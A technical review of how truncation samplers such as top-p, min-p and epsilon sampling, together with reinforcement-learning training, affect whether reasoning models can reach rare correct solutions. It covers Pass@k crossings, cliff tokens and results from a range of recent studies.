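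Li and colleagues report some indirect evidence. Their search method takes a finished solution, swaps in a different token at one step, and lets the model continue with its most likely tokens. If the new branch repeats ten consecutive tokens from an earlier branch that split off at the same place, the method stops it early. They found that, without the early stop, only 17–20% of the stopped branches would have matched the earlier text exactly to the end, but 86–88% would have given the same final answer. This suggests that many token substitutions change the wording but not the answer. However, fewer than 10% of branches triggered the early stop, and every substitute token had already survived truncation, so the result doesn't show how often a removed token has an adequate replacement.

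Truncation makes a problem unsolvable only if every correct trace contains at least one removed token. Suppose that all correct solutions rely on some idea, such as substituting a particular variable. The truncation rule then has to remove every token that could begin the idea, at every point in every reachable trace where the model might otherwise have introduced it. There are many such points if the model can abandon one approach and try another. Later context may also make the idea much more likely than it was at first, in which case the rule keeps its opening tokens.

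Top-p, min-p and top-k differ in how easily they can exclude an idea. Top-p at 0.95 never removes more than 5% of the probability at one step. If the tokens that could begin an idea total more than 5%, at least one of them must remain, however thinly the model spreads the probability over them. Min-p has no such limit. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.30 and 35 others have 0.02 each. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.03 and removes all 35, which together hold 70% of the probability. If those 35 tokens all begin the same idea, min-p has removed the most probable idea at that step. Top-k at 20 would keep 19 of the 35.

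Top-p limits how much probability it removes at any one step, but a model may have many chances to introduce an idea. Suppose it has 20 chances in a trace, each with a probability of 2%, and top-p removes the idea's opening tokens every time. The idea would appear in 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of traces under plain sampling, but in none under top-p. Top-p can therefore completely block an idea that isn't rare under plain sampling, but only if it removes the opening tokens at every chance.

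Some outputs leave little room for rewording. A final answer of 7 has to contain a 7, and a program that calls a library function has to spell the function's name correctly. Even in these cases, the model has usually worked out the answer earlier in the trace, so the required token is likely by the time it has to appear. Truncation is most likely to rule out solutions that need an unlikely choice that nothing earlier in the trace makes more likely.

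### When the Pass@k curves cross

For a single problem, Pass@k rises with the success rate s, so the sampler with the higher s has the higher Pass@k at every k. The curves for two samplers can cross only when they are averaged over several problems and truncation raises s on some problems and lowers it on others.

Take a test on which truncation raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.30 for 90% of the problems. On the other 10%, a correct solution needs a removed token, and the rate falls from 0.001 to 0. The two averages are

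Pass@k (plain) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.8^k) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.999^k)

Pass@k (truncated) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.7^k)

| Attempts, k | Plain sampling | Truncated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1801 | 0.2700 |
| 10 | 0.8044 | 0.8746 |
| 26 | 0.8998 | 0.8999 |
| 27 | 0.9005 | 0.8999 |
| 100 | 0.9095 | 0.9000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9632 | 0.9000 |

Truncated sampling leads through k = 26, and plain sampling leads after that. By then both samplers have solved nearly all of the easier problems, so truncation has almost no advantage left on them. The truncated curve can't rise above 0.9, while the plain curve keeps rising slowly as plain sampling solves more of the hard problems. Someone who chose the sampler by its score at ten attempts would pick truncation and measure 0.900 at a thousand attempts instead of 0.963.

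These rates are invented, and the size of plain sampling's advantage at large k depends heavily on them. If plain sampling solves the hard problems once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, it still moves ahead, at k = 45. But after 1,000 attempts it is ahead by only 0.001, which no ordinary test could detect.

If some of the solutions can still be reached in different words, truncation might halve the rate on the hard problems, to 0.0005, instead of cutting it to zero. At 1,000 attempts, truncated sampling would then reach 0.939, still below plain sampling at 0.963. At 10,000, both would be above 0.999. If truncation raises the rate on the hard problems too, plain sampling stays behind at any number of attempts.

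Researchers have measured crossings of this shape between different models. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with the model it started from, using puzzles about counting animals' legs. With one attempt per question, the trained model solved 28% and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the original solved 40%. Training caused that crossing, so a crossing alone doesn't show that truncation caused it.

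### Hard caps and practical caps

If a model's chance s of solving a problem in one attempt is zero with a given sampler, no number of attempts with that sampler will solve it, so the cap is hard. If s is above zero but too small for success to be likely within the budget, the cap is practical, and more attempts can lift it. At s = 0.00001, an evaluator needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

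Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if s, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is above a threshold ε. This probability depends on the decoding settings, including any truncation. They also calculate that if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on s is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 8,192 failures, this limit is about 0.00037. The true value could be zero or one in 10,000, and we can't tell which from sampling alone.

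With access to the model's probabilities, an evaluator can feed the model a known correct solution token by token and check whether the truncation rule would have kept each token. If the rule keeps them all, there is no hard cap. If it removes one, that exact text is unreachable, but a correct solution with different wording might still be possible. To establish a hard cap this way, the evaluator would have to check every correct solution, which is feasible only when the permitted outputs are very short.

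Plain sampling leaves every token possible, so with enough attempts it can solve any problem that has a correct solution within the length limit. This holds even for an untrained network, so being able to reach a solution this way is almost no evidence of what a model can do. An untrained network that chooses about evenly among 50,000 tokens would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10^470 attempts.

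A hard cap therefore matters in practice only when it removes solutions that plain sampling would have found within a realistic number of attempts. For k attempts, this requires a success rate of around 1/k or more under plain sampling. In the crossing example, the rate of 0.001 is high enough that 1,000 attempts could plausibly find a solution. At a rate of 10^−470, an evaluator would never have seen the solutions that truncation removed.

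### Whether an ideal sampler would remove tokens

If plain sampling wastes attempts on nonsense and truncation can delete solutions, what would the best possible sampler do? Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, treat this as an optimisation problem with Pass@k as the goal. Without any constraints, the answer is useless: put all the probability on one sequence that passes the verifier. That requires knowing a solution already, and it would exploit any fault in the verifier. They therefore add two constraints. The sampler's average entropy must not fall below a set level, and its outputs must not become too improbable under the model. When the entropy constraint is active, the best sampler has the form

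q_i ∝ (p_i × exp(η × V_i))^(1/T)

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i, and V_i is a score that mainly reflects how likely the text is to eventually pass the verifier if it continues with that token. The number η sets how much that score counts, and T acts as a temperature. Every factor is positive, so the sampler makes unpromising tokens rare but still gives every token a nonzero probability.

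This argument against truncation depends largely on the entropy constraint. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a token's probability moves up from zero, so a constraint that rewards entropy always favors giving every token some probability. The formula also requires V, which nobody knows in advance. If V is very low for most of the tail, the ideal sampler would choose those tokens so rarely that truncation would be a good approximation. Truncation wrongly removes unlikely tokens with a high V because its rule depends only on p.

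Finlayson and colleagues show that a threshold rule can guarantee that every token it keeps has a nonzero true probability, assuming the model never gives a token less than a fraction r of its true probability. If a token's true probability is zero, the other tokens' true probabilities add up to 1, so the model gives those others at least r in total. That leaves at most 1 − r for the zero-probability token, so a rule that keeps only tokens above 1 − r always removes it.

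The guarantee is demanding because it requires the model to give every token at least 95% of its true probability at a threshold of 0.05, and at least 99.91% at the 0.0009 floor used earlier for epsilon sampling.

Finlayson and colleagues try to recover some of the legitimate tokens that a threshold discards by using a limitation of language models. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers (roughly 700 to 1,200 in the models they tested), so it can't represent every possible distribution, and its errors on different tokens are linked. Their method looks for a distribution that gives a token zero probability but would still have led a perfectly trained model to the same output. If there is none, the token must be legitimate, however low a probability the model gives it. They combine this test with a limit on how far the model can underestimate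 a token's probability. In a toy vocabulary where the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, the combined test keeps the second and third and rejects the first. Top-k, top-p and min-p can't reject a token while keeping a less probable one.

In pilot tests with GPT-2, a version of this method did better than eta sampling when both were set to drop many tokens, and human raters narrowly preferred its text. A faster approximation cut the computing time to about 0.1 seconds per token. A token that passes the test is one that people might plausibly have written there, but it may still lead to a wrong answer.

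## What the discarded tokens contribute to reasoning

Truncation raises the success rate on a problem when the tokens it removes are more common in wrong traces than in correct ones. Researchers have mostly studied whether they are indirectly. Some have checked how often people choose the tokens that truncation would remove, and others have changed or suppressed tokens in a model's reasoning to see whether it still reached the right answer.

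### How often people choose the removed tokens

In their tests on human prose, Garcés Arias and colleagues also checked whether each truncation rule would have kept the token the person wrote. On average, top-k would have removed 18.1% of the tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50, while top-p would have removed 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. The median human token was the model's first or second choice, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155 because a few tokens ranked very low. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, top-k at 10 removed 42% of the tokens in content words (such as nouns and verbs) and 12% of those in function words.

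These rates are close to the share of probability that each rule cuts (about 18% for top-k at 10), as they would be if people drew their words from the model's own distribution. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the failures of plain sampling on models giving the tail too much probability, but these figures show no such excess in the tail as a whole. There could still be an excess among the very least likely tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that a match on average doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right.

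Probability floors, such as the epsilon sampling described earlier, removed fewer of the tokens that humans chose. In a second analysis, a floor of 0.0003 kept 91 tokens per step on average and removed 4.2% of human choices, while top-p at 0.9 kept 86 and removed 8.8%. Garcés Arias and colleagues attribute this to the floor admitting more tokens where the model spreads its probability widely, but this explanation is incomplete because top-p does that too. To reach 90%, top-p has to keep some tokens with tiny probabilities at uncertain steps, while at confident steps it drops tokens that hold several per cent. A fixed floor never drops a token at one step while keeping a less likely one at another, so no other rule can retain more probability with the same average number of tokens.

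All of this concerns human prose, not model reasoning. A novelist choosing an adjective has many good options, while a model halfway through a multiplication may have only one. The study also measures only whether a word was reachable, not whether it would have helped to solve a problem.

### Forks and rare words in reasoning traces

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. About half of the tokens came from steps with an entropy below 0.01, where one token had nearly all the probability, and 20% came from steps with an entropy above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest average entropy.

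"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" tested whether the uncertain steps mattered by using one temperature for steps with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain steps hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain steps gave far better results than raising it at the others, which could turn the output into nonsense. The paper also reports reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.5% on the 2024 AIME and 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when trained on every token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

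This shows that uncertain steps are important, but truncation may remove little at those steps because it removes only unlikely tokens. If ten tokens each have a probability of 10%, the entropy is high, yet min-p keeps all ten and top-p at 0.9 keeps nine. Truncation does damage at a fork only if a useful branch begins with one of the least likely tokens.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied the unlikely tokens themselves. Among the least probable 1% of tokens in a model's training samples, they found many cases of "but", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". They call these reasoning sparks. The same group also contained stray line breaks and formatting debris. (Their highest-entropy tokens were mostly items like "sqrt" and "times", which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' picture very well.)

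Reinforcement learning tends to make useful unlikely tokens rarer, because it penalizes every token in a failed attempt. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that protects some unlikely tokens in failed attempts, after a min-p filter excludes the tokens they presume to be noise. Qwen3-14B-Base trained this way averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. Training collapsed when they removed the filter. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens instead of the least probable ones also failed.

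This result supports both keeping and discarding unlikely tokens, because some are worth protecting and others are bad enough to wreck training. Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, words such as "wait" were consistently more probable on average than irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", so a threshold can partly separate the two groups. But the study's filter keeps tokens with at least 2% of the top token's probability, while min-p at the common setting of 0.1 requires 10%. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the study's filter protects a "wait" at 0.03, but min-p at 0.1 removes it.

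A mismatch that doesn't arise at test time also complicates the evidence from training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities. The possible discrepancy is largest for unlikely tokens, and it can destabilise training even if the tokens are reasonable.

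A more direct way to judge a step is to measure how much the choice of token changes the chance of success. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define a step's forking value as the variance of the success probability over the possible next tokens. They split it into two factors:

forking value = C × κ, where C = 1 − Σ p_i²

C is the chance that two independent draws give different tokens. κ is half the average squared difference in success probability between the two tokens when they differ. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and leads to success 50% of the time, and the other has a probability of 0.1 and leads to success 70% of the time. Then C is 0.18, κ is 0.02 and the forking value, their product, is 0.0036.

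In Qwen3-8B-Base, C fell exponentially from the most uncertain steps to the least. κ was roughly flat, apart from a sixfold peak in the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens. So picking a different token matters about as much at a fairly confident step as at a fairly uncertain one, but the model rarely does so at the more confident steps. Training weights based on this pattern beat Wang and colleagues' 20% rule by 4–5 points.

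Forking value weights each token by its probability, which makes it a poor guide to rare solutions. If a token with a probability of 0.001 raises the chance of success from zero to one half, its forking value is only 0.00025, even though the problem can't be solved without it. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or just show that the model is uncertain.

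### Forcing, banning and deleting single tokens

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether an unlikely token can begin a good solution. Kim and No forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answer with a particular token and then let it continue normally. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model was right 87.7% of the time when it began with its top choice and 85.4% of the time when it began with its twentieth. The twentieth choice had an average probability of 0.000013, about 50,000 times lower than the top choice's, so top-p, min-p and the usual probability floors would nearly always remove it.

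The forced openings also led to more varied solutions, even after Kim and No excluded the first token from the comparison. When they spread training attempts evenly over several first tokens, the same model's average Pass@8 on four harder benchmarks rose from 55.4% to 59.7%. A low-probability first token therefore doesn't imply a bad solution. But the first token is usually a word like "First" or "Let", which commits the model to very little, and the model was already solving most of the GSM8K problems from its most probable opening.

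Many unlikely tokens later in a trace may be just as easy to replace. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sorts the most frequent of these tokens into largely interchangeable words, such as "Okay" and "Just", and expressions of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Discarding a word like "Okay" is unlikely to stop a model from completing a proof.

Experiments that suppress groups of words have given conflicting results. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports that mathematics scores fell sharply when the probability of selected "thinking tokens" was set to zero, while suppressing the same number of other tokens had little effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) instead lowered the logits of "wait", "hmm", "however" and similar words. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark barely changed, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The results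 may differ because the experiments targeted different words, or because one banned them and the other only penalized them. Neither experiment reproduces truncation, which removes "wait" only at steps where the model assigns it a low probability.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that single tokens can harm reasoning. They generated 64 new continuations from every position in traces from seven small models, to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A cliff token lowers this estimate by at least 0.18, with a stricter threshold where the estimates are noisier. In one trace, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there went wrong.

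Tokens other than the model's top choice made up 2.5–4.8% of all tokens in these traces but 18–62% of the cliffs. The remaining cliffs were the model's top choice, which no common truncation rule would remove, but some of them can't be real. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. A token with a probability above 0.99 therefore can't lower the chance of success by more than 0.01. Depending on the model, 9–48% of the cliffs were tokens of this kind, so their measured drops must be mostly random variation between sets of 64 continuations. Without them, the share of cliffs caused by tokens other than the top choice rises to between about a third and 70%.

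The same arithmetic weakens the case against unlikely tokens. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the likelier one has a probability of 90% and leads to success half the time. If the other token leads to success 20% of the time, choosing it lowers the chance of success from 47% to 20%. If it leads to success 80% of the time, choosing it raises the chance from 53% to 80%. Unlikely tokens can cause large changes in either direction, but Ko and colleagues counted only the drops. They also generated the traces with the developers' recommended truncation settings, so truncation had kept every cliff token they found.

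In their follow-up test, they sampled new continuations of failed attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at another set of grade-school problems. Continuations from just before the first cliff token succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it. At least one of 64 continuations always succeeded when they deleted the cliff token, and at least one succeeded in 86% of cases on average when they kept it. A bad token therefore usually makes only some of the 64 attempts fail.

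### The argument for sampling less

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for stricter truncation. It argues that an uncertain model is often simply wrong, in which case sampling more widely from its distribution only adds errors.

Their main tool is a calibration grid. They feed the model a reference solution one token at a time. At each step they record the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top token, and the rank it gave the reference's next token. They then group the steps by confidence and count how often the reference token ranked first, second and so on. In the most confident group (above 0.8) for a small Qwen2.5 model, the reference token ranked first 90.7% of the time and second 3.9% of the time. They call these frequencies correctness and conclude that correctness falls sharply after the top token.

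But a token scores on the grid only when it matches one particular solution. If two wordings are equally good and the reference solutions use each half the time, neither can score above 0.5. When the top token has a probability above 0.8, the second has less than 0.2, so it was bound to match rarely. Garcés Arias and colleagues made nearly the same measurement on prose, but they counted low-ranked matches as human choices that truncation would lose, while Li, Su and colleagues treat low-ranked tokens as likely mistakes.

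Their second experiment doesn't depend on matching a reference. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems by taking its top token at every step, except when its confidence fell within a chosen range. At those steps, it sampled from the full distribution. Sampling only at the least confident steps did not improve Maj@k and produced few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling at confidences of 0.3 to 0.6.

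The result for the least confident steps may not be informative. In the GSM8K grid, 0% of steps fall in the lowest confidence group, and sampling at steps that almost never occur can't change much. The result for the middle range is more informative, and it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. If the top token has a probability of at most 0.6, the entropy is at least 0.673, just above their threshold for a fork. Both groups therefore found that randomness is useful at steps that Wang and colleagues would call forks.

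Li, Su and colleagues also found that traces with more unlikely tokens were less accurate. Harder problems could explain some of this, since they make a model both less certain and more often wrong.

### What the stricter samplers gained

They built three samplers from this argument. Greedy-Threshold takes the top token when confidence is below 0.3 and otherwise samples from all tokens. Calibrated-TopK looks up the current confidence in the grid and keeps the ranks with a correctness of at least 0.05. Calibrated-ε fits a straight line to the logarithms of probability and correctness, and keeps tokens with a predicted correctness of at least 0.05. Since predicted correctness rises with probability, this amounts to a probability floor set from the data. They also tested ordinary epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.05, more than 50 times the values Hewitt and colleagues used.

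The table shows results at temperature 1 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Sampler | GSM8K, Maj@32 | MBPP, Pass@8 | MBPP, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 38.6 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 63.0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 46.6 | 51.1 | 65.0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.05 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 61.8 |
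| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6 | 44.0 | 60.6 |
| Calibrated-TopK | 47.1 | 50.3 | 64.2 |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1 | 48.6 | 57.8 |

Every form of truncation beat plain sampling, and on MBPP it did so on both Pass@k and voting. The tail evidently contains a lot of noise for a small model at temperature 1. The advantage on MBPP shrank as attempts increased, from 9.5 points to 7.4 for min-p and from 7.0 to 0.2 for Calibrated-ε. That would happen if the removed tokens mattered more at larger k, but 32 attempts aren't enough to show whether plain sampling would eventually overtake truncation.

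Making unlikely tokens rarer by lowering the temperature worked about as well as removing them. At temperature 0.6, the same model with no truncation scored 46.9 on GSM8K, slightly above min-p at temperature 1. The gains from truncation also disappeared in larger models. With 32 billion parameters, plain sampling scored 94.0 and min-p scored 93.6.

The most relevant test for reasoning models used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two years of AIME problems.

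| Test and sampler | Single attempts correct | Maj@32 | Pass@4 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, baseline | 56.1 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| AIME 2025, Greedy-Threshold | 59.9 | 91.1 | 85.6 | 94.4 |
| AIME 2025, epsilon 0.05 | 56.1 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| AIME 2024, baseline | 48.7 | 92.6 | 83.4 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2024, Greedy-Threshold | 55.2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 94.0 |
| AIME 2024, epsilon 0.05 | 54.9 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 92.6 |

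On the 2024 problems, the 0.05 floor was 5.9 points ahead of the baseline at four attempts and 0.7 points behind at 32. The baseline seems to overtake the floor as attempts increase, but each test has only 30 problems, so 0.7 points is about a fifth of one problem. On the 2025 problems, the floor's lead grew with more attempts.

Even with a floor this high, the model solved over 92% of the problems within 32 attempts, which again suggests that most removed tokens have substitutes. But the baseline left only about two problems unsolved on each test, so we can learn very little from these results about whether the hardest problems require tokens from the tail.

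### Rare solutions under a majority vote

Majority voting doesn't show the loss of correct answers that few attempts reach, because it doesn't count them in the first place. If 2% of attempts solve a problem, all by an unusual method, and truncation removes that method, Pass@32 falls from 48% to zero, while Maj@32 was already close to zero. The calibration grid has the same limitation, because a token that begins an unusual method will seldom match the reference solution.

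Li, Su and colleagues acknowledge that Pass@k rewards diversity, and they give this as one reason min-p beat their own samplers on MBPP. They found that even with majority voting, larger numbers of attempts generally favoured looser truncation. The best threshold for Greedy-Threshold fell from 0.6 with 32 attempts to 0.3 with 128.

Kim and No showed that unlikely openings can lead to correct answers, and Huang and colleagues showed that protecting rare words improves training, but neither group identified a problem that a model solves under plain sampling and can't solve once truncation removes a token. Ko and colleagues' method could be adapted to look for one. An evaluator would take a correct trace from plain sampling on a hard problem, find each token that truncation would have removed, and generate many truncated continuations from just before it. If none of them succeeded, but continuations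 that included the token did, that token would be a good candidate for a step the model needs.

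## How reinforcement learning narrows the distribution before truncation acts

A truncation rule acts on a model's next-token distribution, which reinforcement learning changes a great deal. Recent reasoning models often put nearly all the probability on one token even before truncation. If such a model gains little from extra attempts, the cause could be the training, the sampler or both.

### Why rewarding correct attempts concentrates probability

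Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. For each problem, the model generates a group of attempts, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Some versions, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), leave out the division by the standard deviation. With the division, if two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. That happens 99% of the time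 on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, write out what one update does to the logits at a single step. If the model drew token a and the attempt had advantage A, the logit of a rises by ηA(1 − p_a), and the logit of every other token j falls by ηA·p_j, where η is the step size. Suppose that the advantage is simply the reward minus its average, and that the model draws from its full distribution. The expected change in the logit of token a is then

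η × p_a × (Q_a − V)

where Q_a is the chance of success after token a, and V is the average chance over all tokens. The factor p_a is there because the model can only get credit for a token that it draws. Take a fork with three tokens, for which V is 0.426:

| Token | Probability | Chance of success afterwards | Expected logit change, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.0444 |
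| B | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.0491 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | +0.0047 |

C is by far the best choice, but A's logit rises nine times as fast as C's. C's probability falls slightly because A gains more than C from B's decline. In theory, C would recover once B has gone and A is the only competitor. In practice, if eight attempts all reach this fork, there is only an 8% chance that any of them chooses C, and the model may settle on A long before an attempt that chooses C has succeeded.

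GRPO also doesn't reward variety. If two tokens are equally good and one is twice as likely, the more likely token's logit rises twice as fast, so the gap between them widens.

The calculation assumes that training can adjust the logits at each step independently, but a real network shares its weights across all steps. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) give a similar account, which they describe as intuition, not proof. They expect entropy to fall fastest at forks, where the choice of token decides whether the attempt earns its reward. Tokens that affect only the wording appear in both correct and incorrect attempts, so the updates that raise and lower their probability roughly cancel out.

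Many recipes add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should slow the narrowing. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left Pass@1 about the same but made Pass@128 much lower. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of eight, raised Pass@128 a little.

### One or two tokens at a typical step

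Tan and colleagues recorded the next-token distribution at every step while several models answered benchmark questions, about a million tokens per model. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the top token typically held more than 90% of the probability and the top two together held more than 99%. The paper defines these probabilities after temperature scaling but doesn't give the temperature for this measurement. If it was 0.6, the setting in the main experiments, the distribution at temperature 1 would be less concentrated.

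Suppose the top token has 92% of the probability, the second has 7%, and the rest share 1%. Top-p at 0.95 keeps two tokens. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only one, because its threshold is a tenth of the top token's probability, or 9.2%. Once the top token reaches 95%, top-p also keeps only that token. Wang and colleagues found that the top token reached 95% at 60% of the positions in traces from a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model.

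Averages can hide forks, the steps where the model has several real options. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote about 12,300 tokens per answer in these experiments. If an average of 1% of the probability lies outside the top two tokens, plain sampling would pick a token ranked third or lower about 120 times per answer. Those picks need not be spread evenly. If 95% of steps had all their probability on two tokens, the other 5%, around 600 steps per answer, could each have 20% outside the top two, and the top two would still average 99%. At a step with probabilities of 45%, 35%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 3%, top-p at 0.95 keeps five of the six tokens.

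Reinforcement learning may already have done most of the narrowing at an ordinary step, but a truncation rule could still matter at a few hundred forks, where the reasoning can go in different directions. You can't tell from an average over a million tokens whether the useful alternatives at those forks have 8% of the probability or 0.08%.

### Raising the temperature no longer helps some models

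Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied attempts, and Tan and colleagues tested whether it still works. They measured Pass@k for k from 1 to 16 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then fitted a slope of accuracy against temperature. The slope was clearly positive for two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It was close to zero or negative for MiMo-7B-RL and the Qwen3 Thinking models. The most useful comparison is between the two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, because the Thinking version had additional reinforcement learning for reasoning.

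Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking already solved 89.2% of problems on average within 16 attempts at the standard settings. But QwQ-32B solved 90.1% and still benefited from a higher temperature, so a ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

The paper plots no scores for temperatures above 0.6, citing endless looping and worse performance. An appendix describes those results in words. A temperature of 1.0 still helped the earlier models but significantly hurt the recent reasoning models, and at 2.0 every model usually failed to finish its answer.

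Truncation was probably on during this test. The paper gives top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 as the settings for all its baseline runs and mentions no exception for the temperature comparison. A low temperature makes top-p much stricter when temperature is applied first, as in the paper's description of decoding. If a step has only two plausible tokens, the second survives top-p at 0.95 only if the top token's probability at temperature 1 is below about 0.57 for a sampling temperature of 0.1, 0.71 for 0.3, and 0.85 for 0.6. If the split is 92% to 8%, top-p removes the second token at all three temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 could therefore only affect steps where the model was already fairly unsure.

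The test shows that raising the temperature within this range, with these cuts in place, stopped helping some heavily trained models. It doesn't show what plain sampling would find. There is one hint that top-p was not the main obstacle at 0.6: when Tan and colleagues replaced the usual settings with top-k 8 and no top-p, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's Pass@16 barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.1%. That comparison still had a top-k cut, though, and it stopped at 16 attempts. (Their own remedy is a decoding method that draws on the model's intermediate layers, where the distribution is less concentrated.)

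### When the original model overtakes the trained one

If training concentrates probability on solutions the model already tends to find, it should raise Pass@1 and might lower Pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared base models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions that other groups had trained further using GRPO or similar algorithms. The base models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and no worked examples in the prompt.

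With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

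They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves and measured its performance during training. The scores below are percentages. The test split of Omni-MATH has 821 olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, Pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, Pass@256 | MATH500, Pass@1 | MATH500, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
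| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in Pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when Pass@256 had hardly changed and was a point higher on MATH500. Most of the loss at large k came later. Three of the six training algorithms compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the Omni-MATH test at 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning did narrow the distribution in these experiments, but the amount depended on how long training continued.

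Both models were sampled with the same truncation, but it may not affect them equally. Suppose that, after temperature scaling, the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02, and the trained model gives the same tokens 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. Under plain sampling, training has made the third token four times rarer. Under top-p at 0.95, only the base model can still choose it. Truncation can therefore remove tokens that training only made less likely, which might account for part of the base model's lead at large k.

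In one check, they raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC23, a set of 2023 competition problems. If temperature is applied before top-p, raising it also lets more tokens past the top-p cutoff, so the trained model should have regained some of its options. Its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy is only part of the explanation. Running both models with top-p switched off would be a cleaner test.

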